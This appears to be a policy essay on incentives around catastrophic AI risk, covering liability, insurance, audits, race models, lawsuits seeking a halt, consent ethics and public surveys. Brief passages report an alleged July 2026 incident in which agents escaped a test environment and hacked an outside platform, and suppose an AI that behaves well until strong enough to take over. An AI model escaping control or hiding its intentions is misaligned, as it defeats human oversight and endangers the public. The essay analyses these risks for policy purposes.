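Having to pay damages can make a company more careful. A factory that has to compensate fishermen for every fish it poisons will buy a filter if the filter costs less than the compensation. This works only if the factory can afford to pay, and limited liability means that a company's shareholders don't have to cover what the company can't.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of causing a computer failure that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $100 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $200 billion on removing the danger, although society would gain if it did. Even making shareholders liable for everything they own wouldn't help with the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect damages.

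In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, after small accidents that could have been far worse. For example, an AI might have a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of harm, and a one-in-a-million chance of killing every American. The second danger is an expected loss of $3.4 billion, but nobody could sue over it. If courts added $34 billion to the damages for the small accident, the company's expected costs would rise by 10% of that, or $3.4 billion, giving it a reason to make its AI safer beforehand.

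An incident in July 2026 resembles the accidents Weil has in mind. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked an outside platform, and the company did not find out for days. Ordinary damages for such an incident might be tiny compared with the danger it revealed.

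Weil's method is much less useful for the risks that worry Hubinger. If the chance of killing every American were 1%, the punitive damages in the example would have to be $340 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay the full damages only if the risk were below about one in 34,000. The method also works only if small accidents happen first and have the same causes as the catastrophe. If an AI behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, nobody would have a reason to sue before then.

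American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court has also indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will be constitutional, and the $34 billion in the example is 340 times the compensation.

Governments could require AI companies to buy insurance, so that a careless company would pay a higher premium before anything went wrong. But insurers lack reliable data on AI accidents and fear that the costs could be enormous, according to EconoFact. Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as the complaint notes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature,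 and that insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security. CSIS wants the US government to collect reports of AI incidents, as it does for aviation.

Better data would help insurers price the risk of a large cyberattack, but they still would not charge for the risk of extinction, because they would never have to pay that claim. A company could therefore be fully insured against every loss an insurer might have to cover and still have no financial reason to prevent extinction.

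Outside audits avoid this problem because they take place before any harm and don't depend on the company's wealth. An auditor can check whether a company ran the safety tests it promised and whether its monitoring catches planted examples of bad behaviour. But no auditor can certify that the risk of extinction is below 1%, because nobody knows how to measure it. Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them well. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from the company in 2000 and failed to stop the fraud that brought it down the next year. A regulator could choose the auditors and set their fees, but it would still need the power to stop a company that failed an audit.

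### Why companies race when success is a bad bet

A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would still want to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore separates the effect of harm to others from the effect of the contest for the prize. Damages and insurance address the harm but do not change the contest.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model the race to build artificial general intelligence. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays success. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to be disastrous. This happens because a firm with more competitors can take more from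 them by moving a little faster.

In the model, each firm expects to benefit from someone building the AI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. When there are more firms than that, they all keep racing even though each expects to be worse off.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Success is worth 100 to the winner, every firm is equally likely to win, and each firm loses 200 in a catastrophe whether or not it took part. With two firms and a 10% risk, each firm's expected value if AI arrives is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25. If ten firms compete and cut corners until the risk is 30%, each firm's expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 200 = −53. All ten would be better off if none built the AI. But a firm that withdrew would give up its chance of winning and still face the danger from the other nine. Even if its departure lowered the risk to 29%, its expected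 value would be −58, so it does better by staying in.

This helps explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also means a company's investment isn't even good evidence that the company itself will benefit from AI.

In the policy results, more resources per firm always bring AI sooner, but when there are few firms, they also make it safer because the firms can do more safety work. Restricting chips when there are few firms could therefore increase the chance that the AI, once built, is disastrous. A firm that convincingly committed to caution could lead its rivals to slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), and a public project that put safety first might have the same effect.

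Having fewer firms would also reduce the risk in this model, but would conflict with Barr's hope that competition will spread AI's gains. The model also assumes that being first is enormously valuable. Anthropic and OpenAI both earn billions of dollars a quarter, so the company in second place can still earn a lot. That could change if the first company to automate AI research left the others far behind.

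### Whether restraint by one company would matter

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Suppose a company's payoff is 3 if it and its rival both pause, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses alone. If racing alone brings 4, the company should race whatever its rival does. But if racing alone brings only 2, because the extra profit is not worth the extra danger, the company should pause as long as it trusts its rival to pause too. The obstacle is then a lack of trust, and trust is easier to create than a change in what companies want.

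Some executives' statements fit the second case. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models two companies that keep earning money from the AI they already have. In the model, only further development is dangerous, so the danger ends once both companies stop.

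Suppose two companies share a fixed market equally, and a one-month lead would raise a company's share from 50% to 52%, increasing its profits by 4%. Each then has a reason to continue while that month's risk of disaster is below 4%. If both continue, they take the risk but neither gains any share. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each company can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the time the risk outweighs the gain from moving ahead alone. Even that is far too late for the public, because a disaster in this model costs the companies only their future profits.

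Two companies may race until disaster is certain if each finds out only much later that the other has stopped, or if each thinks the other will probably never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but it can backfire when trust is moderate, because each company may wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first. Inspections would therefore have to be quick enough that neither company gained by waiting for the other.

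Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a bleaker conclusion. Two players race to launch an AI worth *V*, and the winner takes everything. Suppose that launching costs 1, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. The expected value of launching is

0.9*V* − 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 0.9*V* − 11

A player who lets the other launch gets no prize but still bears the danger, so its expected value is −10. Launching first is therefore better whenever *V* is above 1.1, even though its expected value is positive only when *V* is above 12.2. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If a catastrophe reduced each player's payoff by 200 instead of 100, the upper figure would rise to 23.3, but the lower one would stay at 1.1, so the greater harm would not weaken either player's incentive to launch first.

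Sharing the prize could remove the incentive to rush. With Tan's payoffs, the loser in the original example would need about 48% of the prize, far more than a company is likely to promise its competitors. Tan also proposes making whoever launches an unsafe AI liable for both players' losses. Nobody could enforce this after extinction, but Tan expects it to deter companies anyway, because they could not know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. Liability would deter them only to the extent that they expected to survive and be able to pay.

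The harm from a catastrophe doesn't affect Tan's comparison because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other launches an equally dangerous AI. If the other would wait too, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −10, and neither should launch unless *V* was above 12.2. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can stop because each one's decision affects the other's. Tan therefore gives good reason to fear the last stage of a race between rivals who can't influence each other, but does not show that AI companies are in that position.

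### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has made the same argument. It has described its work as a calculated bet that, since powerful AI is coming regardless, companies focused on safety should be at the frontier. Musk later started xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google.

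1. Others will build the AI about as soon, whatever this company does.
2. They will build it less safely or use it for worse purposes.
3. By taking part, this company makes the outcome safer overall.
4. No better option is available, such as an agreement to slow down.

Any one company can plausibly claim that if it doesn't build frontier AI, others will. Several companies have similar technology, so if one stopped, the rest would soon reach the same point. The claim is much weaker for all the companies together, or for a government that could restrict them all. Even a single leading company may affect how soon more advanced systems arrive, because its rivals copy methods that work.

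Every company has an incentive to believe that its rivals' AI is less safe than its own, though two rivals can't both be right about this. Tan calls the extra reason to launch that this belief creates the "saviour premium". In the earlier example, if a player thinks its own AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 85%, launching first reduces its expected loss by 5. That is more than the launch costs, so the player would launch even if the AI earned nothing. Greater fear of a catastrophe gives it more reason to launch first.

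The argument also requires that having a safer competitor reduce risk by more than the extra competition increases it. Suppose a careless company would build AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careful one would build it with a 10% risk. If the careful company joins the race and has a 40% chance of winning, the average risk falls to 16%. But if their rivalry makes both companies hurry and adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the average becomes 21%, so the careful company should have stayed out.

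The evidence for this premise is mixed. Tan reports that Amodei wanted Anthropic to be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its precautions to its models' abilities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began partly as safer alternatives to other developers, which added three companies to the race. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, dividing the industry this way increases the risk.

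*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the premises behind a race between powerful nations. It argues that racing leaves less time for safety research and for society to adapt, and makes opponents more likely to race. It also questions whether the winner could completely dominate the loser. If not, coming second would be much less bad than supporters of racing suppose, and cooperation would be worth more effort. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction, but it is less effective against someone who thinks even a modest lead for an authoritarian state would be bad enough.

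AI companies have increasingly asked for a way to slow down together. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that stopping alone would only change who led the field, and that a credible slowdown required leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the means to slow down (Fortune, 2026). The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing by itself (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman and Musk quickly agreed (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

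In OpenAI's statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman went further and proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This would directly address the pressure to race if the companies could measure each other's models and enough of them joined. Shared rules may also suit the companies by relieving each one of pressure to cut corners. The companies' interest in the rules is a reason not to let them write the rules alone, though it is not an objection to the rules themselves.

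These statements make the fourth premise harder to defend. If the leaders of rival companies would all prefer to slow down, each one's claim that the others will race is true mainly because the others are making the same claim. The argument may excuse a company for not stopping alone, but it can't justify all of them racing together. A company that relies on it should support binding rules, even if it would lose its lead as a result.

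Employees can make the same argument, since someone less careful might replace a researcher who resigns. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued against staying. A single resignation may change little. If many careful researchers left at once, the companies would struggle to replace them and might have to slow down, but they would also lose the people most likely to notice and report a danger. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

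### Lawsuits against racing and against slowing down

Companies that agree to slow AI development together face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly making such an agreement. They argue that it broke antitrust law and made their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but the companies' staff say competition prevents that.

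A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Amodei anticipated this problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between the AI companies, or at least enable them. A law permitting specific safety agreements would be a more secure solution.

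On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking a court order to stop them from developing more advanced AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The main weakness of damages is that courts award them only after the harm, whereas an order like this takes effect before it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the plaintiffs object to: letting AI improve itself, developing general or superhuman AI, and releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape control.

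The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own words, including Altman's 2015 prediction about the end of the world, Amodei's 25% estimate and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". These remarks are good evidence that the companies knew about the danger but weak evidence of how large it is. If courts treat honest warnings as admissions of guilt, executives may stop giving them.

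California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Some of the state's courts decide whether a practice is unfair to consumers by weighing its usefulness against the seriousness of the harm. Others require a closer connection to a policy set out in another law, and California's Supreme Court noted this disagreement in 2020 without resolving it. The nonprofits call the five practices unlawful. If they could show that each practice breaks some other law, a court would not need to weigh usefulness against harm.

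But they also argue that the practices are a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's health or comfort. California courts judge reasonableness largely by comparing the harm with the social usefulness of the conduct. The companies could therefore cite the cures and economic growth they hope for, and they would probably add that a halt in California would let someone worse take the lead. A judge would not have to put a price on lives or calculate a risk cutoff, so the result could depend on how the judge viewed a grave harm of uncertain probability.

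The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the practices. An organisation can sometimes do this by proving that it diverted staff and funds to respond to a practice, but the case could fail on this requirement before any court considers AI's benefits and dangers. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the suit and none of the companies had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny.

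Other plaintiffs have asked for less than a complete halt. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and its motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal. Eight states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values. A court may find it easier to order oversight than a halt, because a company could still pursue the benefits it promises if it convinced an outside party that the danger was under control.

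## Whether people must agree to the risk

A court or regulator that let a company build more advanced AI would be deciding for billions of people who had never agreed to the risk. Häggström illustrates the problem with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to open. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse. The driver at least asked you, whereas Sam Altman had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people for permission to risk their lives.

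Häggström was writing in August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5. No catastrophe followed, but that doesn't show that the risk was acceptable, just as a safe landing on the far side of the bridge wouldn't show that the driver was right to jump.

The two cases also differ because nobody knows the odds for a new AI model, and because both the benefits and the possible losses are far greater. Häggström thinks these differences call for even more restraint than in the taxi. That seems right about the unknown odds, but larger benefits can be a reason for less restraint. A passenger with 40 years left to live would be risking about four million times as much time as the jump could save. If AI would add a year to everyone's life, the same person would be risking only 40 times what they could gain. A single chatbot offers far less than an extra year of life, so the taxi comparison fits GPT-5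 better than superintelligence.

The jump is also a terrible bet whether or not the driver asks, so the example doesn't isolate the question of consent. Suppose instead that one of your relatives is bleeding badly and has a 20% chance of dying if the taxi waits, but will survive if it gets across. Jumping would then cause 0.04 deaths on average among the four people in the car, compared with 0.2 for waiting, so jumping has the better expected value. Most people would still want the driver to ask, because the healthy passengers would be taking a risk they could otherwise avoid, though it is less clear that those passengers would be entitled to refuse.

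### Why everyone can't have a veto

A patient can usually refuse medical treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this lets one non-expert veto some treatments against the will of many expert doctors, whereas democracies rely on majorities. A medical veto is workable because a treatment mostly affects the person who refuses it, but an AI that could kill everyone would affect eight billion people. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, about 8,000 would refuse.

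Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would block most large projects and would have stopped much of the technological progress that made the world richer. He cites the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued in 2006 that anything weaker than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Hansson therefore thought that informed consent, an idea from medicine, didn't fit decisions about whole groups.

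Hansson also objected that asking for consent presents people with a finished proposal instead of letting them help develop alternatives. In the case of AI, someone who would accept a 5% risk rather than go without it forever might much prefer to wait ten years for AI with a 1% risk, but a yes-or-no question would not reveal that preference.

A universal veto would also block a pause. If anyone could veto a policy that might lead to their death, a cancer patient hoping for a cure from AI could veto the pause, just as a healthy person could veto the launch.

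### Consent by majority

Häggström's alternative is democratic consent. In his 2025 essay, he calls for elections with well-informed voters and campaigns centred on AI risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the consent of a "solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

No institution could hold such a vote. Americans elect the government with the most power over the leading companies, but they are about 4% of the people at risk, so an American majority could approve a risk to lives that are mostly foreign. Requiring a majority in every country would give even the smallest country a veto. China's 1.4 billion people can't choose their government in competitive elections, and two billion children around the world are too young to vote, although they have the most years to lose.

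Future people can't vote, and if humanity dies out, they will never exist to object. A government could appoint someone to represent them, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner. But a representative could only guess how much risk future people would accept, and those people might also want AI's benefits.

Voters would need to know what they were agreeing to, but they may still be able to consent even though experts can't tell them whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%. Patients agree to experimental treatments with uncertain odds, as long as the doctor is honest about the uncertainty.

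Even if a majority accepts the risk, the minority hasn't consented to it. Democracies tolerate this partly because the losing side can try to reverse a decision at the next election, but nobody could reverse a decision that led to extinction. This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority and to ask people again as the evidence changes.

### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism, a school of moral philosophy, protects individuals better than a majority vote does, without giving each of them a veto. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* explains that, for contractualists, morality is about what we can justify to the people our actions affect. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes T. M. Scanlon's version, in which an action is permissible if it is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

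A person can reasonably reject a risk only if they have a complaint on their own behalf that is at least as serious as the complaints other people would have about the alternative. Contractualists usually compare these complaints one at a time rather than adding them up, so a million mild headaches can't outweigh one death. In the second version of the taxi case, a healthy passenger's complaint about a 1% risk is weaker than the injured relative's complaint about a 20% risk, so it would probably be unreasonable for the healthy passenger to refuse.

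Contractualists disagree about how to judge complaints when nobody knows who will suffer. Johann Frick argued in 2015 for judging them by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante contractualism). Scanlon and others judge them by what eventually happens to people (ex post contractualism).

Suppose air travel kills one person on the ground each year in a country of 100 million. Beforehand, each person faces a one-in-100-million risk and gains the chance to fly, so on Frick's approach nobody has much of a complaint. Ex post contractualism judges what actually happens, which is that one person dies so that others can travel faster, and no single traveller's convenience outweighs a death. It therefore seems to forbid many activities that most people think are fine. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the view as workable but accepts that it needs an answer to this problem.

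Judging risks by each person's prospects, as the ex ante approach does, also has odd results. If a computer could predict whom the aeroplane would hit, that person would have a decisive complaint, although the flights would kill one person either way. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that the approach gives moral weight to irrelevant information about people's identity. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it also can't explain why society owes compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices.

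The two approaches can reach opposite conclusions about AI. Suppose that a successful AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, and that the risk of extinction is 5% if society launches it now and 0.5% if society waits ten years. An 80-year-old American can expect to live about nine more years and has roughly a 60% chance of dying during the wait, while a 20-year-old can expect about 60 more years and has roughly a 1% chance.

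| Person | Expected years left if society never builds AI | If it launches AI now | If it launches AI in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-year-old | 9 | 27.6 | 17.0 |
| 20-year-old | 60 | 76.0 | 79.5 |

Launching now gives both people better prospects than never building AI, so on the ex ante approach neither could reasonably insist that society give it up. The approach also favours launching now over waiting, because the older person would lose 10.6 expected years if society waited, while the younger one would lose only 3.5 if it launched now. Since the theory doesn't sum complaints across people, this would be true even if there were a hundred young people for every old one.

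That result depends on how much AI lengthens lives and for whom. If AI added only five years, the younger person would have the stronger complaint and society should wait. A 20-year-old who would never receive the new treatments would lose three expected years from an immediate launch and gain nothing.

The ex post approach compares the losses people actually suffer. A 20-year-old killed by AI loses 60 years of ordinary life, while an 80-year-old who dies during the wait misses 20 extra years. Because the younger person loses more, launching now is much harder to justify on this approach. But ignoring probability altogether would make a one-in-a-billion risk just as objectionable, and waiting couldn't be justified either, because a 0.5% risk would remain. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live under. That would make a 5% risk worse than a 0.5%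 one, though contractualists would still have to decide how much weight to give each consideration.

Contractualists have written little about whether anyone may build dangerous AI. In the closest work, which is about charity, Rethink Priorities considers whether contractualists should prefer protecting children from malaria to reducing the risk of human extinction. A child who sleeps without a mosquito net has a strong individual claim to help, while a small reduction in extinction risk does very little for any one person. This may be a good reason to buy nets, but it doesn't show that a company may create a new risk of extinction, since declining to pay for protection is different from causing the danger.

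### Deaths from stopping AI

Stopping AI could also cause people to die without their consent. Decker makes this argument in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says everyone will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, and he thinks the only plausible way to prevent these deaths is to develop artificial general intelligence. He would therefore accept a substantial risk of extinction rather than stop AI altogether.

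Decker is too quick to rule out other ways of extending life, and he treats extinction as only a change in when people die. But he is right that a pause would also harm people who haven't agreed to it, such as someone whose cancer AI would have cured next year. Bostrom relies on the same idea when he compares superintelligence with surgery, although surgeons normally ask for consent. The exception for unconscious patients doesn't apply here, because most adults can say what they think about AI.

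Many philosophers reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver rushing to save five people. The driver may leave one other person to die on the way, but may not run over someone trapped on the road, although one person dies and five live in both cases. By the same reasoning, a company that doesn't build AI fails to save the sick, while a company whose AI kills people has helped cause their deaths.

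The American philosopher James Rachels challenged the distinction between killing and letting die in 1975. He described one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance and another who plans to do so but finds the boy already drowning and just watches. The second man seems as bad as the first. The example is convincing, but the second man could have saved the boy easily and at no risk to anyone else. Trying to save people with frontier AI could kill everyone, so the example doesn't show that companies must try.

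A government ban on AI is harder to describe as merely failing to help than a company's decision to stop building it, because a ban prevents others from helping. Similarly, someone who holds back a lifeguard does more than fail to swim out themselves. Holding the lifeguard back would still be right if the lifeguard were about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers. A ban therefore needs good evidence that the AI would seriously endanger other people.

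Even if causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, enough preventable deaths could outweigh the difference. The earlier break-even calculation counted all deaths equally. If AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.8 percentage points to break even. If causing a death is ten times as bad, a cut of 0.08 points would be enough.

Utilitarians, who aim to maximise total well-being, generally see no moral difference here and would keep to 0.8. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion piece, claims that a large fraction of people in AI development are utilitarians or lean strongly that way, unlike the wider population. If so, the people building AI may be more willing to take the gamble than the wider population, on whose behalf they would be taking it.

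### What risks the public would accept

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the catastrophe meant death, someone with 40 years left would be refusing an offer that raised their expected remaining life to 59.4 years. People who refused may care about humanity's survival as well as their own, or they may not believe the promised benefits. Half is slightly short of the majority Häggström predicted would refuse, and he had imagined a much larger offer.

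Noetel also reports that 80% of the Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. This is the same choice as in the example of the two Americans, where looking at prospects favoured an immediate launch. Most of the public would evidently rather wait, although people might answer differently if the question mentioned patients who would die during the delay.

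The finding that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation is less informative, because almost anyone would want a new technology to be that safe if the question left out the trade-offs.

American pollsters mostly ask about the speed of AI development, not about what level of risk is acceptable. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

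Amodei's call for a slowdown about two weeks before the survey may have made people more worried. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Campaign groups have found strong support for strict rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults surveyed in autumn 2025 thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). That goes too far, because the other 95% could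 include people who would accept rapid development with rules. Majorities in the same survey also thought the benefits of advanced AI were good reasons to develop it.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. People could want both and still be happy for development to continue.

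Some results favour AI more clearly. In a July 2026 survey of Americans by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 35.6% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it. Both statements are about AI in general, so these answers don't mean that respondents would accept a 5% risk of extinction. But they suggest that many people who want more caution would not want to give up AI for good.

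People may also answer without much thought. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026. Although 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% of all those surveyed named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may feel that they can do nothing about it, or may give the alarming answer without believing it. In either case, this was not yet the well-informed electorate that Häggström wants.

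None of these surveys found a majority willing to accept a risk as high as Hubinger's 10%, or even the AI specialists' 3%, though most had no question about this. They covered only Americans and Australians, who together make up less than 5% of the world's population. People in poorer countries might accept more risk if they expected to share in the benefits, so nobody knows what a majority of the world would choose.
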